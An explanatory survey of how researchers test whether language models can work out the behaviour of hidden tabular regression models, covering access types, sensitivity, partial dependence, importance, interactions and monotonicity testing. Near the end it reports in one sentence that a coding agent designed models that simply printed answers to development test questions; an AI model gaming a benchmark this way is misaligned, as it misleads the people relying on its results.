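# Testing whether language models can work out how a hidden tabular regression model behaves

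## The hidden model, the reader and the three kinds of access

A regression model for tabular data takes one row of a table, such as the floor area and age of a home, and returns a number, such as a price. Since 2023 researchers have been testing whether a large language model can work out how a fitted model of this kind behaves. They ask it questions with correct answers and check its replies against the fitted model. This matters in practice because agents built on language models now do a growing share of data analysis, including choosing models and reading their coefficients, according to *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals and regulators also increasingly receive prediction models without the data behind them, according to *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), so someone has to work out how those models behave.

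Take a model that prices homes from four features: floor area in square metres, number of rooms, age in years, and distance to the nearest station in kilometres. Suppose that fitting it to past sales has produced this formula, in thousands of dollars:

price = 40 + 3 × area − 6 × rooms − 0.5 × age − 10 × distance

A language model is then asked what an extra room adds to the predicted price of a 90-square-metre home that has four rooms, is 20 years old and stands 1 kilometre from a station. The formula predicts 266,000 dollars with four rooms and 260,000 dollars with five, so the extra room lowers the predicted price by 6,000 dollars. This answer is right because the floor area stays at 90 square metres, so adding a fifth room means smaller rooms, but it will sound wrong to most people who have bought a home.

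The formula here is the *hidden model*, the fitted predictive model that the questions are about. The language model being tested is the *reader*. A *query* is one row sent to the hidden model together with the number it returns. Two queries were enough to answer the question about the room. The model is called hidden even in tests where the reader sees the whole formula and only has to use it. All the tests try to measure *simulatability*, which is how well someone given an account of a model can predict what that model will do.

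### The models that recur

The example above is a linear regression. It multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, so an extra room lowers the predicted price by 6,000 dollars in every home. A decision tree sends the row through a series of yes-or-no conditions (more than three rooms? less than 2 kilometres from a station?) and returns the number stored at the end of the branch. A fifth room changes the price only if it moves the home onto a different branch. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, so the price still moves in steps, but there are many more of them. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) notes that ensembles of trees long dominated prediction on tables and remain strong baselines.

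An additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve. In the notation of *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on such models for survival data,

f(X) = β₀ + f₁(X₁) + … + fₚ(Xₚ)

where each *shape function* fⱼ depends on one feature only. The fifth room can now be worth less than the second, but its worth is the same in a cottage and in a mansion. If it differs between the two, the model contains an *interaction*: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) first implemented in the software package *InterpretML*, is an additive model that builds its curves by boosting, and users often let it add a limited number of two-feature terms.

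A neural network passes the row through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and it can represent interactions among any number of features. Its individual weights cannot be interpreted on their own. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a researcher who predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades. Her linear model uses only the pupil's grade in Portuguese, and its slope of 0.77 is the change in predicted mathematics grade for each additional point in Portuguese. Her neural network uses all the features and cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but a large weight in it may raise the prediction, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights.

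Unlike the other models, TabPFN is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Its makers pretrain it on large numbers of synthetic tables. For a new table, it takes the training rows as part of its input and returns predictions in a single pass, without changing its weights. A model like this has no short fitted formula to print for a reader. The first version, from 2022, only sorted rows into classes; the second generation added regression and was evaluated on tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, according to *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (2026). A technical report on version 3.5, *TabPFN-3.5*, appeared in September 2026.

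Several of the most informative tests concern clinical models that predict whether a patient will die. These can be treated as regression models because they usually compute a number, the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), before converting it to a probability p. In Liu and Yang (2026), *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the function that the reader calls returns the log-odds, so every question about house prices can also be asked about this number. The size of a change in output depends on which scale is used. A fall of 1.0 in log-odds lowers a risk of 50% to 27%, but a risk of 90% only to 77%. For the same reason, a model that is additive in log-odds is generally not additive in probability. Whether the output rises or falls with a feature is the same on both scales.

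### The model, the data and the world

The question "What does an extra room add?" can be about the hidden model, the data or the world. For the hidden model, the answer is minus 6,000 dollars. For the data, suppose that homes with one more room in the sales records are also 18 square metres larger on average, and otherwise similar. They then sell for about 3 × 18 − 6 = 48 thousand dollars more, which is a correct answer about the data. How much more a buyer would pay if the owner put up a partition wall or built an extension is a question about the world, and the records may not contain the answer. The test is about the hidden model, so a reader that replies "about 48,000 dollars more" fails it, even though the reply reflects a sound idea of the housing market.

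Freiesleben and colleagues complain that research on interpretable machine learning often conflates two of these aims, auditing a model and learning about the phenomenon it represents. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show how much the answers can differ. They fitted a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then divided each prediction among the features using Shapley values, a game theory method for sharing credit. The version of the method that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit, because the model never uses it. The version that keeps the correlations did give it credit, because body mass index is correlated with features the model uses.

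Two further experiments show that neither version is better for every purpose. For loan applicants who wanted to lower the default risk that a model assigned to them, the first version picked out far better features to change. But when the task was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response, the second version recovered more of them from a sparse linear model. So an examiner can't mark a list of "important features" right or wrong without first saying what the list is for, and the same applies to a language model's answers.

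A pattern that holds in both the model and the data can still be unsafe to act on. A well-known model of pneumonia deaths assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, a case that Lipton (2016) retells in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The pattern was present in the records because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment. Doctors on the project still regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the work by one of its researchers. "Asthma lowers the output" is therefore true of both the model and the data, but a hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of it would put them in danger.

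A reader already knows a good deal about houses and pneumonia, so it can score well without examining the hidden model if that model behaves the way the world does. Some experimenters remove this overlap between prior knowledge and the model's behavior. In a simulation study, Liu and Yang planted effects on ten invented laboratory values with neutral names, so medical knowledge was no help. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, swapped "male" and "female" in a model of survival on the Titanic and found that GPT-4's description changed accordingly. GPT-4 also described the result as counterintuitive.

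### What the reader gets to see

With a *written description*, the reader receives text that the fitted model prints about itself. For the house-price model, that could be the formula, which the reader can use to calculate the answer. Singh and colleagues built their suite of 200 questions on this kind of access. How much the text helps depends on what the model can print. A tree can print all its branches. For a less transparent model, the text may only rank features by importance, and nobody can calculate minus 6,000 dollars from "rooms: third most important". The text can also be too long. For an additive model of pneumonia risk, it ran to 43,592 tokens (the word fragments in which language models measure text). The version of GPT-4 that Bordt and colleagues used could not process that much at once, so they gave it one curve at a time.

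With *fixed examples*, the reader gets a set of rows with the hidden model's outputs and cannot get more. Suppose it has the model's prices for ten homes. If no two of them differ only in the number of rooms, the reader has to infer the effect of a room. If the model is known to be linear, five sufficiently varied homes are enough to determine the formula's five unknown numbers exactly. Without that knowledge, ten homes determine very little, because infinitely many trees, curves and networks fit the same ten prices but can give different prices for other homes.

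With *query access*, the reader chooses the rows and sees the outputs, but no weights, code or description. It can get the predicted price of the four-room home, change the four to a five and get the new prediction. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) gave an agent this kind of access in *FIND*, a benchmark in which language models describe unknown functions. They contrasted it with earlier methods, which captioned input-output pairs that someone else had selected. Their agent ran the function on inputs it chose and revised its hypotheses as the outputs came in. "What is the predicted price of this home?" is a fair test for a reader with a description or a set of examples, but a reader with query access can simply look up the answer. To test that reader, the examiner has to ask for something that no single query returns, such as the floor area at which the price reaches 300,000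 dollars, or whether the price ever rises with age.

Any of the three kinds of access can come with a *calculator*, a tool in which the reader runs numerical code, for example to evaluate a long printed formula or to fit a line through the ten example homes. If the reader also has query access, the code can call the hidden model. In the clinical audit by Liu and Yang, the prediction function accepted an array of patients, so one call could contain thousands of queries. The reader audited each model in three separate runs and made a median of 12 calls per run. The tool ran each piece of code in a fresh process for at most 60 seconds and gave the reader no access to the weights or files.

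"Query access with a calculator" therefore combines two advantages, the freedom to choose inputs and the ability to compute with the results. The simulation study by Liu and Yang partly separates them by comparing three readers: one with a network's weights in its prompt and no tools, one whose calculator holds the weights, and one whose calculator holds only the prediction function. No reader chooses its queries and then does the arithmetic unaided, so the study can measure what the weights add but not the separate effect of choosing inputs.

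### From simulatable models to language models as readers

The idea behind the tests predates their use of language models. Lipton wrote in 2016 that papers called models "interpretable" without agreeing on what the word meant, and he separated several meanings. The strictest was simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He concluded that no family of models is inherently interpretable, since a deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of features may be harder to step through than a compact neural network.

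Lipton treated this as a property of a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned it into tasks an experimenter can score. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output", as in the plain prediction question about a home. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and must say what change would make the model return a different, desired one, as in the search for the floor area that brings the price to 300,000 dollars.

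Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran an early test with house prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, they asked people to guess what a linear model would predict for New York apartments. Everyone first saw ten apartments with the model's predictions. Some participants also saw the coefficients of the model, which used either two features or eight. Those who saw two coefficients guessed best, while those who saw eight did even worse than people who had only the examples, so a fuller description does not always make a model easier to predict. Participants also estimated what each apartment had sold for, which let the researchers measure knowledge of the model separately from knowledge of real prices. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 per bathroom, it predicted far too high a price. A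 participant who expected that prediction had understood the model, even though the prediction was wrong.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, went further in excluding background knowledge. Their participants read rules about the meals and medicines of fictional aliens, with a new alien for every question. Some questions asked for the system's recommendation (plain simulation), and some asked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. A third kind asked whether the verdict on a recommendation would change if one observation changed, which is close to asking what an extra room does. (They call these questions counterfactual, though Doshi-Velez and Kim had used the word for the search for a suitable change.) This third kind was the hardest. In the experiment on rule length, people took about 14 to 21 seconds longer on these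 questions than on plain simulation and were less accurate. Only 367 of the 900 recruits remained after screening, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions, so the accuracy figures overstate how well the general public would do.

Experiments like these are slow and expensive, and researchers have begun to replace the participants with language models. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, re-ran one user study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though the models differed in how closely they matched people. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compared 14 language models with the participants in five human studies, checking only whether the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had. Agreement was mostly positive but uneven. In the study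 where health professionals had used explanations to improve a model, 12 of the 14 leaned towards the human ranking, but the confidence interval excluded zero for only five of them.

Singh and colleagues also replace the human participant with a language model, but for a different purpose. The language model is the intended user of the description, so how a person would have answered no longer matters. Multiplying twenty coefficients without error would make a language model a poor stand-in for a human participant, but it is useful when the model is the intended user. The change also loosens Lipton's "reasonable time", which he had tied to the limits of human cognition, because a language-model reader with a calculator can evaluate a formula of a hundred terms instantly, whether or not it could explain any of them.

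## What the questions ask and how many queries an answer needs

A reader that has worked out what an extra room does to one home in the linear house-price model knows the answer for every home. Few fitted models are that regular. The following hidden model has only four features, but nearly every type of test question has a catch here:

f(x) = 10 + 3 × max(0, x₁ − 2) + 2 × x₂ × x₃

The features x₁, x₂ and x₄ range from 0 to 5, and x₃ is either −1 or +1. The output stays level until x₁ reaches 2, then rises by 3 for each unit of x₁. Increasing x₂ raises the output when x₃ = +1 and lowers it when x₃ = −1. The formula does not use x₄.

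### The effect of a change in one row

*Sensitivity* is the change in output when one feature of a row changes by a stated amount h and the other features stay the same:

f(x + h·eⱼ) − f(x)

Here eⱼ is a one-unit step in feature j alone. The examiner runs the hidden model on both rows and subtracts the outputs, and a reader with query access can do the same with two queries. With x₂ = 0, moving x₁ from 1 to 4 changes the output from 10 to 16, so the sensitivity is 6.

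A reader that works from the slope gets this wrong. The slope is 0 at x₁ = 1, which suggests that adding three units will change nothing, and 3 at x₁ = 4, which suggests a change of 9. For this reason, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, argue for replacing slopes with differences between two predictions. In their housing example, they raise the average number of rooms in a Boston district from 6.54 to 7.54, hold every other column fixed and compare the outputs.

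The difference is exact for any model, but it doesn't show how the prediction changes between the two points. Scholbeck and colleagues add a measure, built like the R² of a regression, of how closely the prediction follows a straight line between them. For the step from 1 to 4 it is 0.67, where 1 would mean a perfectly straight line. Moving x₁ halfway, from 1 to 2.5, adds only 1.5, less than half the effect of the full step.

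Slopes are even less useful for trees, whose output is a series of flat steps. Suppose a tree imitates f, with x₂ = 0, by returning 10 while x₁ is below 2.5, then 13 up to 3.5, 16 up to 4.5 and 19 beyond that. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the three jumps, where it is undefined. Moving x₁ from 3.0 to 3.4 leaves the output at 13, but moving it from 3.4 to 3.6 raises the output to 16. A reader that probes a tree with very small steps will nearly always conclude that the feature has no effect.

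Large steps can cause a different problem by taking the row outside the data on which the model was fitted. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest, an average of many trees, on values between −5 and 5. One-unit steps that started above 4 gave irregular effects, which they advise against interpreting. A question about such a step still has a correct answer, because the forest returns a number for any row, but that answer has little to do with the data.

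Singh and colleagues also ask what happens when two features change at once. Their readers got these questions right less often than questions about single changes. Adding the separate effects gives the right answer only if the two features do not interact. When x₂ = 1 and x₃ = −1, for example, raising x₂ to 3 lowers the output by 4, and switching x₃ to +1 raises it by 4. These effects sum to zero, but making both changes together raises the output by 8.

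### The input that produces a stated output

A *crossing point* question asks at what value of one feature, with the others unchanged, the output reaches a target. With x₂ = 0, f reaches 14.5 at x₁ = 3.5, because 10 + 3 × (3.5 − 2) = 14.5. A reader who has the formula can solve for x₁ directly. Otherwise, the reader can query the model and use bisection. The output is 10 at x₁ = 0 and 19 at x₁ = 5, so the crossing lies between them. The midpoint, 2.5, returns 11.5, which is too low. The next midpoint, 3.75, returns 15.25, which is too high, so the crossing lies between 2.5 and 3.75. After nine halvings, the interval is 5/2⁹ wide, or just under 0.01. This takes eleven queries, including the two end points, and ten times the precision would take only three or four more.

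A reader that assumes a straight line can stop after the two end points, but it will answer 2.5 when the output is 11.5.

An examiner can write such a question by starting from an answer. Singh and colleagues choose an input, run the fitted model on it and give the reader the output as the target. This guarantees that an answer exists, but there may be others. If the target is 10, every x₁ from 0 to 2 is correct, and an examiner who accepts only the original input will reject other correct answers. It is safer to run the hidden model on the reader's value and compare the output with the target. With a tree, an exact match may be impossible. The tree described above never returns 14.5, since its output jumps from 13 to 16 at x₁ = 3.5, so the examiner has to ask where the output first reaches or exceeds the target.

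A related question is which input gives the highest output. For f, the highest output is 29, at x₁ = 5, x₂ = 5 and x₃ = +1, with any x₄. In the version that Singh and colleagues use, only one feature varies, so the answer depends on the rest of the row. For f, the best x₂ is 5 when x₃ = +1 and 0 when x₃ = −1. A reader that looks for the overall maximum by improving one feature at a time can get stuck. If it starts with x₃ = −1 and adjusts x₂ first, it sets x₂ to 0. Switching x₃ then makes no difference, so it raises x₁ to 5 and stops at an output of 19.

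### Effects averaged over many rows

"What does x₂ do to the output?" names no row. The usual answer is an average called the *partial dependence* curve, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, write for a table of N rows as

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) × Σᵢ f(v, the other features of row i)

The examiner computes one point on the curve by setting feature j to v in every row, running the model on all the rows and averaging the outputs, then repeats this for other values of v. With 20 values and 1,000 rows, this takes 20,000 queries. A reader whose code can call the hidden model can easily make that many, but one that has to type in each query can't.

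Suppose the features of f vary independently and evenly over their ranges. As x₂ goes from 0 to 5, the output rises by 10 in half the rows and falls by 10 in the other half, and the average curve is flat at 12.7. The average curve for x₄, which has no effect on the output, is also flat at 12.7, so nobody could distinguish the two features by their average curves.

Goldstein and colleagues built almost the same case. They simulated 1,000 rows in which the second feature raises or lowers the outcome depending on the sign of the third, and fitted boosted trees. The average curve made the second feature look irrelevant, but when they drew one curve per row, about half sloped up and half down. The same problem occurred in a random forest fitted to real data on Boston house prices. The average curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, although predicted prices tended to rise with age in districts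 where homes had many rooms and to fall with age where they had few.

The average also depends on which rows the examiner uses. If three quarters of the rows have x₃ = +1, the curve for x₂ rises by 1 per unit, although the true rate in each row is either +2 or −2. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the average curve of one feature depends entirely on how the other is distributed. An examiner asking for an average effect therefore has to specify which table to average over.

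The curve also depends on the averaging method. Suppose that x₃ is −1 in every row where x₂ is below 2.5 and +1 otherwise. Partial dependence still combines each value of x₂ with both values of x₃, including combinations that never occur, so its curve stays flat. Baniecki and colleagues define two alternatives. Conditional dependence averages only over rows whose x₂ is close to v, and its curve falls from 12.7 to 7.7, jumps to 17.7 and climbs to 22.7. Accumulated local effects add up small changes measured in nearby rows, and their curve falls by 5 and then rises by 5. All three are correct, but a reader will fail if it gives a different curve from the one the examiner computed.

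*EFFECTOR* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes software that measures how much an average curve leaves out. For each feature, it reports the spread of the average curve and the spread of the individual effects around that curve. In a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, these spreads are 122 and 96 rentals for the hour of the day. The individual effects vary this much because the network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. One average curve per feature reproduces 70.3% of the variance in the network's outputs, and separate curves for different kinds of day and weather raise this to 90.2%.

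### Importance, inert features and interactions

Importance has several definitions, which can rank the same features differently. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a model's reliance on a feature as the prediction error after swapping that feature's values between rows, divided by the original error. A value of 2 means that the error doubles, and 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. Calculating this ratio requires the real outcomes as well as the model's outputs. The paper also allows subtracting the original error instead of dividing by it. If the errors are squared and the outcomes differ from the outputs only by random noise, this difference equals the average squared change in output that the swap causes, which can be measured with queries alone. Gkolemis and colleagues instead use the spread of the average curve. For f, with the features again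 independent and evenly spread, the two measures are as follows.

| Feature | Standard deviation of the average curve | Average squared change after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3.0 | 17.8 |
| x₂ | 0 | 16.7 |
| x₃ | 5.0 | 66.7 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 |

A question about importance has to specify the measure, because x₂ matters no more than the unused x₄ by the first measure but almost as much as x₁ by the second.

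Importance is also a poor guide to sensitivity, for example when it is measured with Shapley values. Because x₁ does not interact with any other feature, its Shapley value is its contribution to the output minus its average contribution of 2.7. At x₁ = 2.9 this value is zero, but raising x₁ by one unit adds 3 to the output. At x₁ = 1.5 it is −2.7, but a small change in x₁ in either direction leaves the output unchanged.

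Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that produces shares adding up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, and that treats each feature of an additive model separately. For model families as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule for reading such shares can guarantee better than random guessing about whether the output rises or falls near a given row. This is a worst-case result, so they also ran experiments on eight datasets, five of them tabular. The two best-known methods of this kind scored close to guessing in almost all of them. They conclude that simply querying the model many times can be better for a well-defined question.

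An *inert* feature is one that never changes the output, that is, f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in that feature. Two queries that differ only in one feature prove that it is not inert if their outputs differ, but prove very little if the outputs match. In a row with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, neither raising x₁ to 2 nor switching x₃ changes the output, so a reader that tested only this row would wrongly conclude that x₁ and x₃ are inert, although they are the top two features in both rankings.

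A hidden model fitted to data can respond slightly to a feature that has no effect in the formula behind the data. In an illustration by Singh and colleagues, the data come from the formula 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with a third feature that plays no part. The linear model fitted to these data still gives the third feature a coefficient of 0.03. Singh and colleagues take some of their correct answers from the fitted model and others from the known formula. They ask for features with a "negligible" effect, so the third feature can count despite its coefficient of 0.03.

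Two features *interact* if the model cannot be written as a sum of two parts, each containing only one of them. The reader can detect an interaction with four queries by measuring the effect of one feature at two values of the other and comparing the results. In f, raising x₂ from 1 to 3 adds 4 when x₃ = +1 and subtracts 4 when x₃ = −1. These effects differ by 8, so the two features interact. A difference of zero would rule out an interaction only on those four rows.

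To score the strength of an interaction over a whole table, Friedman and Popescu proposed what is now called the H-statistic in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). It compares the joint average curve of two features with the sum of their separate curves, after shifting each to an average of zero:

H² = Σ (PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ)² / Σ PDⱼₖ²

For x₂ and x₃ this gives H² = 0.25 and H = 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. For x₂ and x₄ it gives zero divided by zero, because all three curves are flat. In a fitted model those zeros are usually small random numbers, and their ratio can be large. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) warns of this instability and notes that no critical value exists above which H counts as evidence of an interaction. In a test on simulated data in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), H missed the real interaction and was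 highest for two pairs of features that the true formula does not contain. An examiner who uses H as the answer key could therefore mark a correct answer wrong.

### Monotonicity and the limits of finite querying

A model is *monotone* in feature j if its output never falls as that feature increases, whatever the other features are:

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all the other features are equal

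The definition for an output that never rises as xⱼ increases reverses the inequality. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, call monotonicity weak when the other features are held fixed. Their strong version lets the other features differ in any way, so two rows with the same xⱼ must satisfy the inequality in both directions. Their outputs must therefore be equal, which means that no feature other than j can have any effect. Questions about monotonicity are almost always about the weak version.

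The output of f never falls as x₁ increases. It never falls as x₃ increases either, because x₂ is never negative. Two queries are enough to show that it can fall as x₂ increases. With x₁ = 0 and x₃ = −1, raising x₂ from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 8 to 6.

Refuting monotonicity is easy in this way, but no finite number of queries can prove it for a feature that varies continuously, unless the reader can assume something about the model. Suppose a reader queries x₁ at 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 5, and the eleven outputs never fall. A second model, identical to f except that its output is 5 lower when x₁ is between 4.1 and 4.4, would return the same eleven outputs but is not monotone. Any dip narrower than 0.5 can fit between the queries. Boosted trees can easily produce such a dip because they add up many small steps.

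The same dip can make bisection give a wrong answer. With x₂ = 0, the second model's output rises through 14.5 at x₁ = 3.5, falls back through it at 4.1 and rises through it again at 4.4. Bisection converges on 3.5 without any queries near the dip. The reader is then right, by luck, if the question is where the output first reaches 14.5, but wrong if the question is for which values of x₁ the output stays above 14.5.

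Assumptions can close the gap, as linearity does for the house-price model. A weaker assumption is a limit on how steep the model can be. If the output never changes by more than L per unit, a bump of height ε must be at least 2ε/L wide, because the output has to go up and come back down. Bilodeau and colleagues use such a limit to calculate how likely n random queries are to expose a feature that looks inert. Over a range of length δ, the probability is

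1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If x₄ had a bump of height 0.3 somewhere inside its range, and the output could change by at most 3 per unit of x₄, the bump would be at least 0.2 wide. Each random query would then have at least a 4% chance of hitting it, and 74 queries would find it with 95% probability. Only 27 evenly spaced queries would be certain to find it, because the gaps between them are narrower than the bump. Bumps lower than 0.3 could still go undetected, so the reader has shown only that x₄ has no effect larger than that.

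This calculation covers one feature in one row, and a dip may appear only for particular values of the other features. Trying eleven values for each of ten features would take about 26 billion queries. Random queries have the same problem, since Bilodeau and colleagues show that the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In their example with ten features, the output can change by at most 1 per unit, and the reader wants to know whether a 5% change in the features changes the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries around a single row are enough to detect such an effect there with over 90% probability.

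When every feature is a yes-or-no answer, it is possible to check every row, although 20 features already produce about a million rows. An approximate answer takes far fewer queries. Computer scientists have studied random tests that only have to distinguish monotone functions from functions that are far from monotone. According to *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (2025), even these tests need nearly as many queries as the square root of the number of features.

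An examiner who has the formula knows without any queries that f is monotone in x₁, because the only term containing x₁ never falls as x₁ grows. A reader with only query access can at best report that it has found no violation. If the test accepts only "yes" or "no", the reader has to claim more than its evidence shows to be marked correct.

### Searching for violations with a decision tree

Random queries are an inefficient way to look for a violation. Sharma and Wehrheim developed a more targeted method. It builds a decision tree as a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the hidden one, and uses logic to search the tree for violations. The method involves no language model, although a reader with a calculator could run it.

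1. The program queries the hidden model on many rows, most of them random, and fits a decision tree to the outputs.
2. It translates the tree into logical formulas for two rows, x and x′. It adds the conditions that xⱼ is no larger than x′ⱼ, that the other features are equal and that the tree's output for x is higher than for x′.
3. It passes all this to Z3, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that there are none.
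4. If Z3 finds a pair, the program generates variations on it, by ruling out values that it has already seen and by reversing conditions along the branches of the tree.
5. It queries the hidden model on these pairs. If one of them violates monotonicity there too, the search is over. If none does, the program adds the rows on which the tree was wrong to its data, fits a new tree and starts again.

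Their example is a decision tree for bank loans, fitted to a table in which longer employment contracts never go with smaller loans. The tree breaks this pattern. Z3 finds two applicants who both earn 30,000 dollars, but the one with a contract length of 9 gets a high loan and the one with a contract length of 10 gets only a medium one. For f, a good tree would give lower outputs for higher x₂ wherever x₃ = −1, and Z3 would return a pair of rows showing this, which two queries to f could confirm.

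Sharma and Wehrheim tried the tree method on 90 models that sort rows into ordered classes and found violations of monotonicity in 68. A method that spreads random pairs as widely as possible found violations in 58, and a standard random testing tool found them in 42. Every violation is genuine, because the program checks each pair on the model itself, but nobody knows how many of the 90 models are non-monotone. Ten of the models came from software with a setting that is supposed to guarantee monotonicity. The tree method found violations in two of these, and the random methods found none.

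Finding no violation is much weaker evidence, because Z3's proof that no violating pair exists applies only to the tree, and the hidden model may still have a dip that the tree does not reproduce. In nine of the 90 models, at least one of the random methods found a violation that the tree method missed. All nine came from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate, and Sharma and Wehrheim suspect that the trees imitated them badly.

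The method also works for models that return numbers. In *Property-Driven Black-Box Testing of Numeric Functions*, Sharma, Melnikov and colleagues (2023) used either a decision tree or a neural network as the surrogate and let the tester specify other properties, such as a limit on steepness or the absence of interactions. They tested four learned regression models for eleven properties. The method found 30 violations, while the standard random tool found 22. It also showed that none of the four models was monotone, which the random tool showed for only three.

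## Answering from a written description of the model

A written description of a model can make queries unnecessary, but only if it contains the information needed to answer the question and the reader does the calculation correctly. Such tests measure the description and the reader together, so it is often hard to tell which caused a wrong answer.

### Reading one curve at a time

Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, gave GPT-4 the curves of an explainable boosting machine that predicts deaths from pneumonia. Each curve is flat between jumps, so a list of intervals and values reproduces it exactly. In the list for age, the value is −0.467 for 18 to 50.5 years and 0.503 for 88.5 to 106 years. Each value is the amount age adds to the log-odds of death.

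When GPT-4 was asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, it found the right entry, 0.29, and converted it to a probability of 57.2%. Lengerich and colleagues count this answer as correct, but only the lookup was correct. The regression model also adds an intercept and the contributions of all the other features, so 57.2% would be the predicted risk only if these summed to zero, which would make the predicted risk 50% without the age term.

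They then asked GPT-4 for the average increase in risk from five more years of age. GPT-4 compared two entries, 0.216 and 0.29, and reported a rise from 53.8% to 57.2%. The researchers call this reply factually correct but incomplete, because it covers only one part of the curve. The reply also contains an arithmetic error. A log-odds of 0.216 converts to 55.4%, not 53.8%, so the rise by GPT-4's own method is 1.8 percentage points, not 3.4.

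A follow-up by Bordt and colleagues counted correct answers rather than reporting such anecdotes, using 31 curves from several models. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, and many of its mistakes were on curves whose values had many decimal places. It recognised monotone curves in 11 of 12 cases, but also called non-monotone curves monotone in 9 of 50 cases, mostly when the dips were slight. When it first listed several large jumps and then chose among them, it found the largest on 27 of the 31 curves. GPT-3.5 read 3 of the 75 values correctly, recognised monotone curves in 2 of the 12 cases and found the largest jump on 9 of the 31 curves.

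None of these questions required GPT-4 to add values from several curves, which it would have to do to predict a patient's risk. If a reader gets 85% of values right, as GPT-4 did, and its errors are independent, it will read all five curves correctly for a patient only about 44% of the time.

### From a printed model to a graded answer

Singh and colleagues give the reader the entire printed text of a model at once. Each of their tests works as follows.

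1. A program generates a table from a known formula. In the example from the previous section, this is 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with x₂ playing no part.
2. It fits a regression model to the table. Here this is ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.
3. The fitted model prints a description of itself: y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, followed by details such as the strength of the penalty.
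4. The reader, GPT-4o, receives this text and one question, for example what the model predicts when x₀ = 2 and the other features are 0.
5. A grader compares the reply with the correct answer, here 2 × 2.98 + 0.01 = 5.97, and marks it as a pass if it is within a numerical tolerance.

The reader gets a description of the model but cannot query it or use a calculator. It also probably wrote out few intermediate steps, since Singh and colleagues estimate that the prompt and a "short response" together take about 1,050 tokens per call.

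In the ridge example, GPT-4o passes three of four questions and fails the inverse one, which asks for the x₀ that makes the output 8.50. Solving for x₀ takes one subtraction and one division. Singh and colleagues attribute the failure to the form of the text. The equation contains the necessary information, but the reader has to solve it for x₀, whereas the possible outputs of a decision tree are written at the ends of its branches.

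There may be a simpler explanation, because the numbers in their example are inconsistent. They say they obtained the target, 8.50, by running the model at x₀ = 2.18 with the other two features at 0. The printed formula gives 6.51 there and reaches 8.50 only at x₀ = 2.85. With x₁ = 1, it would give 8.48 at x₀ = 2.18, so the most likely cause is an error in the caption. But if the question given to GPT-4o contained the same error, correct algebra would have led to 2.85, and the grader would have marked that answer wrong.

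The 200 tests fall into six categories. Singh and colleagues had a coding agent design new regression models to do well on 43 development tests, and held back the other 157. The held-out tests show whether a model's text helps with questions the agent had never seen. This was a sensible precaution because some of the agent's models just printed the answers to development questions.

| Category | What the tests ask for | Development tests | Held-out tests |
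|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which features matter, and in which direction | 6 | 26 |
| Point simulation | The output for a given row | 17 | 26 |
| Sensitivity analysis | The change in output when inputs change | 6 | 26 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | The input that produces a stated output | 2 | 26 |
| Structural understanding | Properties of the whole model, such as where its output is highest | 2 | 26 |
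| Complex function simulation | The output when the data come from a formula with interactions, thresholds or curves | 10 | 27 |

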